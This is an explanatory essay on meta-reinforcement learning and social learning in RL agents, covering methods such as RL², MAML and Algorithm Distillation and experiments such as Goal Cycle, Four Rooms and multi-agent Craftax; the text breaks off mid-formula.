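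In some of Wang and colleagues' bandit games, the payout rates of two arms always add up to 1, so a failure on one arm is as informative as a win on the other. When tested on independent arms, agents trained on these games did worse than agents trained on independent arms. This is because a player that wrongly assumes the arms are linked can fail to settle on the better one. The ideal player for linked arms keeps a tally, counting a win as a point for the arm it pulled and a failure as a point for the other arm. If the arms pay out 30% and 10% of the time, a pull of the 30% arm moves the tally an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points towards the other arm, and a pull of the 10% arm moves it 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points back. The player therefore keeps switching, pulling the better arm twice as often as the worse one on average, while a player without the false assumption would settle on the better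 arm.

Not every change in the environment after training hurts performance. Agents trained on linked arms paying out 25% and 75% of the time did at least as well on the harder 40% and 60% pairs as agents trained on those pairs. The assumption that the arms were linked still held for the harder pairs.

### Three ways to adapt, and what happens outside the training tasks

Beck and colleagues sort methods of fast adaptation into three families, according to how much of the inner loop the designers build in.

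A general memory, as in RL², has almost no built-in structure. It can react after a single step, so a robot cook that has touched a hot stove once need not touch it again. However, training is long and unstable. Recurrent networks are hard to train by reinforcement learning, and transformers can be harder still. Transformers have nevertheless become more common in meta-RL, according to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, a 2025 paper, because they can use the whole history without compressing it into a fixed-size state. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the development from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which needed automatically chosen training tasks and distillation (training one network to copy another) to make this approach work at scale. General memories often do badly outside the training distribution, so a robot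 that never encountered a stove in training is unlikely to learn to use one from memory alone.

Task inference trains the agent to produce an explicit estimate of the task. In a simulator, the designers know where the stove is, so they can train part of the network to predict its coordinates from the agent's experience and pass the prediction to the policy. If they don't have that information, they can train the estimate to predict the next state and reward, as variBAD does. The extra signal tends to make training more stable. But information that improves predictions doesn't always help the agent earn reward, so an agent given a bonus for reducing uncertainty may spend time inspecting the decorations on the kitchen wall.

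How the agent uses its estimate of the task also matters. PEARL, another task-inference method, samples one possible task from the estimate at the start of each trial and acts as if that task were the true one. A robot using PEARL to find a stove along a curved counter would walk to one candidate spot, return to its starting point at the end of the trial, and then try another spot. A Bayes-optimal robot would follow the counter until it found the stove. Task inference fails when the estimate cannot represent the new task, and *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, a 2025 paper, reports that methods of this kind often perform poorly outside the training distribution.

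Gradient adaptation keeps an ordinary learning algorithm as the inner loop and trains only its starting point. The best-known version is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. It plays a task with the initial weights φ₀, collects data D₀ and takes a step uphill on the estimated return:

φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(D₀, φ₀)

The agent then plays the task again with φ₁. The outer loop adjusts φ₀ to raise the return of the updated policy, so training has to differentiate through the update. This requires second derivatives, which are noisy and take a lot of compute. In the simplest form K = 1, so the trial that supplies the data doesn't count towards the score.

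MAML changes its weights at test time, so it gives up the advantages of freezing them. It also needs whole trials, usually many, to estimate the gradient of expected reward, and may repeat a harmful action several times before learning to avoid it. But it can keep learning on a task unlike any in training, because following the gradient doesn't depend on having seen the task before. The guarantee is weak, since the process heads for a local optimum and a single noisy step can make the policy worse.

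*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, describes the same trade-off, in which gradient methods generalise better, while general memories need less data but specialise too much. Beck and colleagues don't think the trade-off is necessarily inherent to the problem. Some researchers already combine the two, using a memory for the first trials and fine-tuning the weights if it fails. Engineers who insist on frozen weights can't use that fallback, so they depend more on having trained on the right tasks.

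### Copying a learner

Reinforcement learning in the outer loop can also fail to find a strategy that the network can represent. On the hardest of Duan and colleagues' bandits, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the RL² agent averaged a total reward of 439, against 464 for the Gittins index, a classic method that is optimal for a closely related problem. They then trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins index's choices. That network performed as well as the index, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

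Algorithm Distillation trains a model to imitate the process of learning. Engineers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and record its whole history on each, from clumsy early trials to competent late ones. They then train a sequence model, typically a transformer, to predict the next action from the history so far. Because the algorithm improves over each history, the model can predict its actions well only by predicting improvement. On a new task, the model's own trials make up the history, and it continues the pattern of improvement with its weights frozen. Run and Ding describe the result as imitation of the original algorithm's progress through the context.

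The history must cover many trials to show any improvement, so the inputs are long. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model that processes long inputs with less computation.

A Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action in a given state, rather than to imitate another agent's progress. Each training example contains some recorded experience of a task, one state from that task and the best action in that state. To predict the action, the model has to infer the task from the experience. At test time, it acts, adds the result to its recorded experience and predicts again. The method avoids the circular problem of exploration in training, but it requires the best actions for every training task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) loosens this requirement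 by training on data from imperfect agents and giving more weight to actions that did better than those agents' average.

A common test for such models is Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with an invisible goal on one of its 100 squares. The agent sees only its own position. It may need most of the 100 steps of the first trial to find the goal, but if it remembers the square, it can return in at most 18 moves. The 2026 paper trains on 80 of the goals and holds out the other 20. A model could do well in training by learning to search only the 80 training squares, and it would then skip the 20 held-out ones.

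### Few tasks or many

That shortcut is a form of memorising, but it can look like adaptation because the agent still uses its experience to work out which known task it is in. Suppose training includes only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 90%. The agent's best strategy is to find out which one it has. If this agent is then given a fair coin and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, it becomes practically certain that it has the 20% coin, because that result is less unlikely with the 20% coin than with the 90% coin. An agent trained on thousands of different coins predicts about 50% heads.

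Both players are Bayesian, but the first acts as if the training tasks were all that exist, while the second has learned the range they came from. To follow the first strategy, a network has to store every training coin, which is easy with two coins but takes much more room with thousands. Keeping two tallies takes the same room however many coins there are. So as the training tasks become more varied, the general procedure needs less storage relative to memorizing them.

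Several recent experiments show the switch from memorising to generalising in transformers trained on small prediction problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a 2025 paper, compares trained transformers with a memorising player and a generalising player on coin-like problems and on fitting straight lines. In all its settings, training on more tasks moved the transformers from memorising to generalising. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, from November 2026, follows the process over time in a simplified model. With 10 training tasks, error on the training data kept falling while error on new tasks rose, but with 100 tasks both fell steadily.

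The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports on 480 transformers trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from ranges of different widths. With too few tasks, the models failed even on new tasks inside the range. With many tasks from a narrow range, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only the models trained on many tasks from a wide range handled both. A wider range also needed more tasks to fill it, so spreading a few tasks across a wide range made performance worse. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that varied training can carry over to tasks that had no chance of appearing in training.

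Unlike the transformers in these studies, which are given their data, an agent has to collect its own. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built Banyan, a gridworld in which an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. The map, the objects and the shape of the recipe can each vary separately. They trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to new ones. Success dropped less at the switch when the first set was more varied. In a second environment, where a moving point pushes objects around, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points after training on one recipe to about 50 after training on 1,000.

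In these experiments the weights kept updating after the switch, which revealed a problem that agents with frozen weights don't have. Over a sequence of ten sets of tasks, moderate variety helped agents learn the later sets, but agents with very varied training plateaued on new tasks while still improving on old ones.

Banyan is weaker evidence that variety teaches agents to adapt in context. Its rules for combining objects are the same in every task, so an agent can store them in its weights and apply them to a new recipe without inferring any hidden fact. A version of Banyan whose rules changed from episode to episode would test this more directly.

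## Why do agents not learn from experts by default, and what changes that?

In Goal Cycle, agents trained alone never got past their first goal, and adding experts to the grid did not change that when Ndousse and colleagues trained a new agent with PPO on its own reward. The agent had a memory, and two experts were following the hidden order in front of it, but in all five training runs it took its first point and stopped.

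An agent may ignore an expert simply because the expert knows nothing that the agent can't already see. Learning from experts can help only in environments where the expert knows something the agent can't see, as in Goal Cycle.

### When watching an expert is useless

DeepMind's 2022 preprint on GoalCycle3D, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, includes a short argument that a tabular agent can't learn to use an expert if it sees the full state and the expert has no effect on its reward. Tabular agents store a separate value for every combination of state and action and don't generalise between similar states. The work was published in a journal in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

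To see why, split the state into x, everything about the environment that matters for reward, and e, the expert's position. The learner's actions change x, while the expert moves about by itself. The value of taking action a and playing perfectly from then on is

Q(x, e, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′|x, a) Σ P(e′|x, e) max Q(x′, e′, a′)

where the sums run over the possible next states and the maximum over the next action a′. Start with a table of zeros and apply this rule repeatedly. The reward R doesn't depend on e. If the values on the right don't depend on e′ either, the probabilities of the expert's moves simply add up to 1 and drop out, so the new values on the left don't depend on e. The expert's position therefore never enters the table, and the best action is the same wherever the expert stands. If Goal Cycle displayed the correct order on the screen, a perfect player would have no use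 for the other agents.

The expert would even slow a tabular agent down, because with 100 possible expert positions, the agent has to learn 100 copies of every table entry separately.

This argument does not apply to GoalCycle3D for two reasons. The order is hidden, so the expert's movements give the agent information that the rest of the scene does not. The agent is also a neural network, which responds similarly to views that look similar and can miss distinctions that a table would keep. In a complicated 3D world, following another player may be easier to learn than reading the terrain, even where the terrain gives the same information.

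*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that fits the argument well. The experiment trained an agent in a two-room layout with a goal in one of the eight corners, and the goal's corner changed between episodes. A scripted expert always knew the right corner and walked to it. The learner got a reward only for reaching the goal itself, not for following the expert, and the expert was not scripted to teach.

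The learner saw the whole layout from above. When its view included the goal, it performed equally well with or without the expert, and the expert's presence didn't slow its training. When the goal was hidden, the learner with an expert did clearly better. This makes sense, because a searcher that knows only that the goal is in one of eight corners has to visit 4.5 of them on average, and seeing which room the expert enters rules out half of them. The gain appeared with a standard algorithm, A3C, and no extra training signal. It also didn't require memory, since an agent that can always see the expert can follow it step by step.

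Borsa and colleagues then added rooms one at a time, so an agent that ignored the expert had more to search. Two extra rooms were enough for the expert to make a clear difference. On the largest of these layouts, lone agents with a hidden goal didn't always finish the task, while the agent with an expert finished almost every time, nearly from the start of its training there.

In a second set of experiments, the learner saw only a local window around itself, so it had to keep the expert in sight. The expert did not help in a single room. It did help in the larger layouts, even when the learner could see the goal from nearby, because the expert's route narrowed down where the goal might be. The trained agent looked for the expert, got as close as it could and followed it to the goal. It could do this without further training in a nine-room layout, reaching goals in places it had never seen.

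Without the expert, the same agent went to a goal if one was in view and otherwise waited in its starting room for the expert to appear. It had travelled through these rooms many times without learning its way around them, because following had never required it. To fix this, Borsa and colleagues hid the expert with a probability that rose every 250,000 training steps, from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and finally 1. The agent learned to do the task alone. Its weights were still changing during this period, so the result shows that an agent can learn a set of rooms after first relying on a guide, but not that it can remember a single demonstration.

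### Why a demonstration can leave no trace

In Borsa's rooms, the learner could reach the goal by wandering, and it got there more often when it happened to go where the expert went. Ordinary training could therefore teach it to connect the expert's behaviour with reward. Ndousse and colleagues ask what happens when the learner never gets a reward from which to learn that connection.

One example is a small grid with a locked door. A player has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a green tile, which gives the only reward. A novice moving at random almost never does all of this. An expert on the same grid does it regularly, so the novice sees the door being opened, which it could hardly have done itself.

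Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change the weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Rₜ

where Rₜ is the discounted reward that the novice collects after step t. Each term makes the action that the novice took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. If the novice never reaches the green tile, every Rₜ is 0, every term is 0, and the weights stay where they were. The expert may have opened the door ten times or never entered the grid, and the update is the same. The expert's own reward doesn't help, because each agent learns only from its own.

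Instead of Rₜ, PPO multiplies by the advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent estimated. This only delays the problem, because once the agent has learned to expect no reward, receiving none gives an advantage of zero.

Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, fails more gradually. It reduces the squared error

(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

A new network starts with small random values, say ε₁ for the next state and ε₂ for the present one, so without reward the error is (γε₁ − ε₂)². Reducing this error ties each state's value to that of the next state, and for a while the network learns something about which states follow which. But with no reward, all the values shrink towards zero. When the door opens, the target for that new state is also zero. A network that outputs zero for everything already matches this target, so learning to distinguish an open door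 from a closed one would not reduce its error.

The novice doesn't see the expert's observations or choices. It sees the expert as part of how the scene changes from one step to the next, so the novice can learn what the expert does only by learning how the scene changes. An agent without reward has no pressure to learn those changes.

The argument is exact for the locked door but only approximate for Goal Cycle, where the first goal always gives a reward of +1 and the gradient is not zero. Further visits lose reward on average, which trains the novice to stop after the first goal. Some of those visits follow an expert's route and earn reward, but a network that doesn't represent where the expert went has no way to separate them from the others, so it learns from the average.

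### Predicting the next view

Ndousse and colleagues' remedy is to train the same network on a second job that doesn't depend on reward. From its memory of what it has seen and the action it has just chosen, the network has to predict its next view:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(aₜ, sₜ)

L_aux = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted picture and the real one. If an expert is in view, the next picture depends on where the expert goes, so the network can lower the error by learning how experts move. The first time a door swings open, the error is large, and the network's weights change to reduce it whether or not the novice received a reward.

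The picture first passes through three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, then a fully connected layer and the LSTM memory. From there the network splits into three branches. One gives the probabilities of the seven available actions and one estimates future reward. The third takes the memory's values together with the chosen action and builds up a predicted picture, through layers that mirror the first three. Because the branches share everything up to the memory, corrections from the prediction branch also change what the policy branch has to work with. The complete training loss is

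L = L_policy + 3·L_aux + 0.1·L_value − 0.00001·L_entropy

where L_value is the error in the estimate of future reward and the last term slightly favours varied actions.

This loss makes the agent's memory likely to contain the expert's movements, but it doesn't reward copying them. The agent has to learn to copy the expert from the ordinary reward. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners that watched an expert without trying to infer its goals developed more expert-like representations, especially when they learned a model of their environment. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from modelling the environment.

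Predicting a whole picture is an indirect way to make a network notice another player, who fills one of the 49 tiles in view. The DeepMind group used a narrower target in GoalCycle3D. Its "attention loss" trains the network to predict only the other player's position relative to itself. The true position comes from a sensor used only in training, and the loss is switched off whenever the agent is alone. The group also trained agents that each lacked one of three ingredients, which were the attention loss, memory and an expert. Averaged over ten runs each, all three versions failed to solve even part of the task.

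### Making experts worth watching

The prediction loss works only if agents have something to gain from the experts, and Ndousse and colleagues designed Goal Cycle so that they would. Their most important choice was the penalty of 1.5 for a wrong tile. Agents trained without it had little reason to watch anyone, because with three goals and no penalty, a blind guess earns 0.5 on average and reveals the order. These agents learned to work out the order for themselves, much as the experts did, and in a later test with four goals they did about as badly as the experts. Biologists have found the same pattern in animals, which rely on each other most when exploring alone is dangerous or takes a lot of effort.

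The penalty makes experts hard to train, since agents trained at the full penalty stop visiting tiles. The group therefore used a curriculum that started with a low penalty and raised it. In one example, the penalty was 0.5 for the first 81,920 episodes and then rose to 1. At 0.5, a blind guess among three goals still earns 0.25 on average, so the agent keeps visiting tiles and can learn to use the results. By the time guessing loses reward on average, the agent guesses blindly for at most one visit.

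The colours show the novice whom to follow. They imitate prestige bias, the tendency of people and some animals to copy those who seem successful. Each agent carries a running score c, which changes at each step according to

cₜ₊₁ = 0.99·cₜ + rₜ if the reward rₜ is zero or more, and cₜ₊₁ = 0 after a penalty

A squashing function turns c into a shade between red and blue. After a single reward, c is 1 and the agent is about 73% blue. If it then earns nothing for 100 steps, c falls to 0.37 and the shade to 59%. One mistake wipes out the score, however long the agent has been playing well, so a very blue agent has recently visited several goals in a row without an error. (Read literally, the formula makes an agent with no score an even mix of the two colours, although Ndousse and colleagues describe it as red.)

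The agent's colour also shows whether it chose the right goal. An RL² agent receives its last reward as an input, but this network receives only the picture, which includes the agent's own tile. The prediction loss therefore covers the agent's colour too. To predict whether the agent will turn bluer or redder on the next tile, the network has to learn something about the order, even before it has learned to use the order to get reward.

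### Five training runs of each kind

A training run with three agents on the grid lasted about 1.5 million episodes and took about 30 hours on a desktop computer. Besides the plain PPO agent, the researchers trained a lone agent with the prediction loss and an agent with a "reconstruction" loss, which only requires the agent to reproduce its current view. They also tested the prediction loss with imperfect experts.

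| Agent | Experts on the grid | Result over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss, alone | none | all stop after one goal, return at most 1 |
| Plain PPO | near-optimal | all stop after one goal, return at most 1 |
| Reconstruction loss | near-optimal | better than both of the above |
| Prediction loss | near-optimal | best overall, four of five above the experts |
| Prediction loss | imperfect | better than lone agents, one of five above the experts |

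The most important comparison is with the lone agent, which had the same network and the same extra loss but made no progress. So the prediction loss doesn't fix poor exploration in general, and the improvement depends on experts being present. The plain PPO agent shows that experts don't help without the loss.

The averages don't show that a run tended either to reach the experts' level or to fail completely. Ndousse and colleagues left out confidence intervals because the results were so far from a bell curve. Someone who trains one such agent can't count on it performing well.

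The ranking of the two extra losses is also uncertain. The table's figures come from *Learning Social Learning* (2020), the first version of the paper, whose text and captions agree that the prediction loss did best. But in the appendix of the 2021 version, a plot of the next-view prediction loss is labelled with the name of the reconstruction agents, so the names seem to have been mixed up between versions. There were also only five runs of each kind, and each run either worked or didn't, so a difference of one or two successes could be luck. The difference between having an extra loss and having none is much better supported.

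In Goal Cycle, a learner can outscore the experts by following them instead of testing tiles to find the order of the goals. With three goals, even a perfect player loses an average of 1.25 reward per episode to this testing. A novice that follows the experts avoids that loss, though it loses some time by waiting. Quicker routes between the goals may also account for part of its margin.

The novices with imperfect experts did better than lone agents, so an expert doesn't have to be excellent to be useful. But these novices overtook their experts in only one run in five, compared with four in five for the novices with near-optimal experts. A mediocre player offers less to copy, and its mistakes are harder to tell from its discoveries.

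### Depending on the experts

Ndousse and colleagues followed one of the successful runs through training and tested it at intervals in games without experts. At first the agent played well alone, having learned to test tiles and work out the order for itself, which the lone agents never managed. After about 500,000 episodes, its score alone dropped while its score with experts stayed high, because it now followed experts when they were present and otherwise didn't explore. Not exploring was a cautious choice, given the penalty.

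Up to that point, every training game had included experts. The agent then continued training with 75% of its games played alone and 25% with experts. It could still play three-goal games alone and use experts when they were present, including in games with four goals. It also scored higher alone than agents that had only trained alone.

This last comparison sounds stronger than it is. Agents that trained only alone stopped at 1, so the bar was low, and the result comes from a single run. The penalty curriculum also produces agents that can work out the order unaided, so company isn't the only way to learn this. What the experiment does show is that an agent can pick up a skill in company that it fails to find alone under the same rules, and that later solo practice can preserve it. The GoalCycle3D agents point in the same direction. In a small flat world they learned to follow the expert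 first and to test goals for themselves much later, and the DeepMind group never saw the testing appear in agents that hadn't first learned from an expert. (The group's main method for making agents remember a demonstration is to hide the expert partway through an episode.)

### A larger game where the remedy did nothing

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) later tried the prediction loss in a much richer environment, with discouraging results. They adapted Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, so that several agents could play at once. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, eat, drink and fight off zombies, and get a reward for each of 22 achievements.

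They trained a new agent alongside experts and compared it with an agent that couldn't see them. The invisible experts still placed crafting tables that the agent could use, so any difference had to come from watching, but there was none. The agent that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements per episode. The one that could see them averaged 14.44 without the extra loss and 15.44 with it, and all these figures vary by more than one achievement.

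Part of the explanation is that the agents drifted apart. The extra loss in this version trains the network to predict other players' positions and belongings, so it provides no training signal when nobody is in view. Ye and colleagues had also tried having the network predict the agent's own surroundings, as in Goal Cycle, but this made the agents considerably worse. They then rewarded agents for staying close together. The agents stayed closer but got less reward from the game itself. Ye and colleagues suspect that following others isn't worthwhile until agents can quickly learn skills that way, because followers gather and explore less.

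I think the design of the test explains more. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, only 0.4 above the agent that never saw them, so the novice had almost nothing to gain. The crafting rules are also the same in every episode, so an agent can store them in its weights, as in Banyan, and an expert that starts each episode on an unfamiliar map has no extra information to reveal. In Borsa's rooms the expert knew the goal, and in Goal Cycle the experts soon find out the order. The goal and the order change between episodes, so watching is useful even to a fully trained agent. Craftax would be a fairer test if its recipes changed between episodes and the experts knew the current ones.

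Agents built on language models also struggle to benefit from others. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents played a bandit game with 25 arms. Agents following a hand-written rule earned more when they could see their peers' choices. But three language models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token than they did alone, partly because they crowded onto the arms their peers had found and stopped trying others.

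## Do agents that learn from experts succeed in environments they have not seen?

An agent that follows experts well in three-goal Goal Cycle may have learned something that works only there. To test this, Ndousse and colleagues trained agents on the three-goal game, froze their weights, and put the agents into three environments they had never entered. Each environment had its own experts, and the agents could watch them and adjust their behavior during the episode.

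### Four goals, four rooms and a maze

The first new environment was Goal Cycle with four goals. The second, Four Rooms, is a 17-by-17 grid divided by walls, and the third, Maze, is a 19-by-19 grid. Both have a single goal, which moves each episode, and the agent has to find it before time runs out. In Four Rooms the goal is in one of sixteen corners, and the reward for reaching it falls steadily from 1 at the start of the episode to 0 at the end. Agents trained in Goal Cycle had probably never met walls like these, and being able to work out the order in which to visit goals doesn't help when there is only one.

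Ndousse and colleagues published the scores as bar charts without listing the values, so the table gives only the ordering. All four kinds of agent had trained only on the three-goal game.

| Agent | How it learned the three-goal game | Four goals | Four Rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social learner | beside experts, with the prediction loss | above the original experts | above the solo learners | above the original experts |
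| Original expert | with a penalty that rose in stages | large negative scores | moderate | poor |
| Solo learner | alone, with the prediction loss | poor | poor | poor |
| Imitation learner | by copying recorded expert play | below the original experts | below the original experts | below the original experts |

The solo learners are a weak comparison because they never got past one goal, even in training. The original experts are a better one, since they played well with three goals but still lost heavily with four. One likely reason is that an agent in the three-goal game only needs to know which way to go round. With four goals, every loop through three tiles includes a penalty. If the reward for each visit depends on the previous tile, a lap in the better direction earns two rewards and one penalty, or 0.5, and a lap in the other direction earns three penalties, or −4.5. An expert that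 turns round after every penalty never finds a safe loop. An agent that stopped after its first goal, as the solo learners did in training, would have scored 1 and beaten that expert.

The social learners didn't need to solve this problem because they could watch the new experts solve it. Watching also helps more in the four-goal game, where even a perfect player loses three times as much by finding the order without help.

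The most direct sign that the agent's ability to follow experts transferred comes from a training run in which it began to depend on them after about 500,000 episodes. Its score in the four-goal game with experts was poor before then and rose afterwards. The network's architecture stayed the same throughout, so the change in strategy explains the transfer better than the architecture does, though this is only one run.

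The result for Four Rooms is less certain than the other two. In the 2020 version of the paper, Ndousse and colleagues reported that the social learners beat the original experts there, but they averaged only the best three of five runs, which favours a method whose runs tend either to work or to fail completely. The 2021 version shows every run, and in it they claim a win over the original experts only in the four-goal game and in Maze. Four Rooms is also the easiest of the three for an agent that has learned to look for yellow tiles, so the original experts were at less of a disadvantage there.

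### Copying the expert's moves, or copying the habit of watching

The imitation learners had better information in training than the social learners did. Ndousse and colleagues used behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, which takes recordings of what the expert saw and did and trains a network to choose the same action from the same view:

L = −E[ log π(a_expert | s_expert) ]

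The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the expert's move. The social learners never had access to an expert's view or actions, and saw the expert only as a coloured shape moving across their own patch of the grid. Most of them still scored higher than the imitation learners in the three-goal game.

In the new environments, the imitation learners did worse than the original experts every time, according to the results section of the 2021 paper. (The paper's introduction describes the two as similar. Either way, the copies were no better than the originals.)

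This is roughly what we should expect from a network trained to copy experts. The recorded experts found the order by testing tiles, so the network learned to do the same, and it had the same trouble with four goals. Those experts played well without following anyone, so the network had little reason to pay attention to other players during training. As a result, it had not learned to use the new experts that appeared in the test.

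Cloned behaviour also tends to drift. A small mistake puts the agent in a position that the expert never visited and the recordings don't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. Training episodes lasted about 250 steps. If a cloned agent has a 1% chance of departing from the expert's choice at each step, it has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of doing so at least once in an episode.

The social learners were trained on reward, without being told which action to take. They earned reward by waiting while an expert tested the tiles and then following the expert, so they learned to do that. The imitation learners learned the experts' own way of playing the three-goal game, including how to test the tiles. Both kinds of agent can end up walking the same route in that game. Maze has no tiles to test, so the imitation learner's method doesn't help there, but following whichever expert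 is present still leads to the goal.

However, some imitation methods would make a stronger comparison than behaviour cloning. These methods, including several for robots, take a demonstration of the new task as input, so they could have used the new experts.

### What the comparison leaves open

The new experts were present for every agent, but only the social learners had trained to use them. The tests therefore show that a habit of following experts carries over to new environments, not that social learners understand those environments better than other agents do. Their advantage would presumably shrink or vanish in a maze without experts. The tests also lack a useful comparison with an agent that trained alone on many kinds of maze and goal game, as in meta-RL, and that explores well by itself. If that agent did as well as the social learners, agents would not need experts to perform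 this well.

Someone also had to train the new experts. The method helps where competent agents are already at work, such as on roads full of human drivers, which is the use Ndousse and colleagues have in mind.

All three tests are navigation tasks, which are unusually well suited to following an expert. Any agent that reaches a goal gets the reward, and the expert's position reveals almost everything the follower needs. An agent watching someone open a combination lock would learn little from where that person stands. Ndousse and colleagues list manipulation tasks, and experts whose goals differ from the learner's, as future work.

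The learners could also see which agents were successful, because agents turned blue as they collected rewards. In an earlier post on the project, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), Ndousse warned that a high-scoring agent may be using a rule as simple as following "a blue agent", and proposed testing such agents alone. Colour helps less in an environment with a single goal, because an expert earns nothing until it arrives, so the agents probably relied partly on how the experts moved. Ndousse and colleagues also tested the social learners in Maze with two randomly moving agents alongside the experts, and the social learners still beat the other agents. This suggests they don't simply follow anything that moves, but a random mover is easier to ignore than a competent agent heading for a different goal.

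The post also describes two experiments that help explain why agents learn to follow experts. In the first, agents trained in cluttered grids, where they had to find a goal, return to a random place and find it again. On average over five runs, novices learned no better beside experts than alone. The task was easy enough to learn directly, and novices seldom got close enough to an expert to see much. In the second, the novice played Goal Cycle with the goals invisible to it but visible to the experts. This novice became a very reliable follower, though it never reached the experts' level. The social learners that did well in Maze had learned to follow in a game where exploring alone led to penalties, and they might never have learned it if they had trained in mazes.

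### A richer game with little left to learn

Ye and colleagues looked for the same benefit in their multi-player version of Craftax and found none. They trained a new agent for 100 million steps in each of several conditions. In the "half" condition, the experts disappeared from the agent's view after the first 50 steps of every episode. The scores are the average number of achievements per episode, out of 22.

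| What the agent could see | Without the prediction loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | not tested |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84, and all the agents' scores have a margin of about 1.3. Ye and colleagues summarise them as a transmission score, which expresses the gain from having an expert as a share of the expert's own score. It came to −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it. (The caption of their table gives these two the wrong way round. Without the loss, the agents that saw experts scored 0.88 lower on average than the one that didn't, and −0.88/15.84 is −0.056.)

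Both scores are indistinguishable from zero, since their margins of error are about 0.08. But the solo agent performed almost as well as the experts, so even a learner that matched the experts exactly would have had a transmission score of only 0.025, less than a third of the margin of error. The results rule out a large harm or a learner that far outdoes its teachers, but they can't distinguish a learner that matches the experts from one that gains nothing from them.

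A second problem is that Ye and colleagues compared agents trained separately with and without experts. The transmission measure, which comes from DeepMind's work on GoalCycle3D, instead compares one trained agent's scores with and without an expert. If the agent with experts in view learned twice as fast, but the solo agent caught up before the 100 million steps were over, their final scores would be equal and wouldn't show the benefit. The test also used the same rules as training, so it isn't evidence for or against transfer to a new kind of environment.

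Agents in this game helped one another even without watching each other. In separate runs, four agents that learned together from scratch were more likely than a lone agent to reach some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal and placing a furnace. Ye and colleagues tracked who built each crafting table. When an agent used a table, it had built that table itself less than 10% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split among four players. An agent that finds a finished table can skip building one, whether or not it saw anyone build it.

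### When the environment changes after the demonstration

In the tests so far, the experts knew the environment as it currently was. Several studies from 2026 loosen that condition, mostly in small simulations with hand-written learning rules.

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* reports simulations of a learner in a 10-by-10 grid, made of four walled blocks that can be turned and rearranged into 6,144 layouts. Four squares give noisy rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. Every other move gives a reward of −1, and an attempt ends at the first positive reward or after 40 moves. The learner makes ten attempts beside an expert that has already practised 120 times in the same layout, then ten more alone. When the expert leaves, nothing changes in one version, two of the rewards swap places in the second, and the starting squares shift in the third.

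The simulated learners learn from the expert without trying to work out what it wants or knows. Some use decision biasing, which makes them more likely to step towards the expert. Others use value shaping, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of any move they see the expert make. The researchers combined each rule with two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores a value for every move in every square. A model-based learner also records where each move leads, and uses this map to rehearse moves and update its values between steps.

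While the expert was present, every social learner did better than the best solitary one. After the expert left, the performance of the learner that used decision biasing without a map fell sharply, below that of a model-free learner that had never had a teacher. It had followed the expert along only a few paths, so its values for the rest of the grid were poor, and it had no map to correct them with. The decision-biasing learner with a map kept improving alone in the unchanged grid and ended up ahead of all the value shapers. When the rewards were swapped, nearly all the learners did worse at first, but all those with maps recovered. When the starting squares moved, the social learners with maps stayed ahead of the solitary one.

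The collapse resembles that of the imitation learners in Goal Cycle, where copying moves also left agents with nothing to fall back on when circumstances changed. The comparison is limited because the learners here kept updating their values during the test, which an agent with frozen weights can't do. The walls also didn't move after the demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowledge gained from an expert remains useful when the layout changes.

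Copying peers also helps less when the environment changes quickly. In Jha and colleagues' bandit game with 25 arms, ten agents following a hand-written rule could each copy a peer's last choice and payoff. Over 100 rounds, each earned about 26 more reward than agents that learned alone, mostly because they found good arms sooner; the solitary agents had nearly caught up by the end. The advantage held when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every 10, because the copied information went out of date sooner.

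### Whom to watch, and for how long

Goal Cycle's colours spared its agents from having to judge who was worth watching. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, removed that help. Their learner sees which arms other players pull but not what they earn, and the other players may be experts, beginners, random or after something else. For each player i it calculates

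Zᵢ = Σ π_own(a) · π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c)

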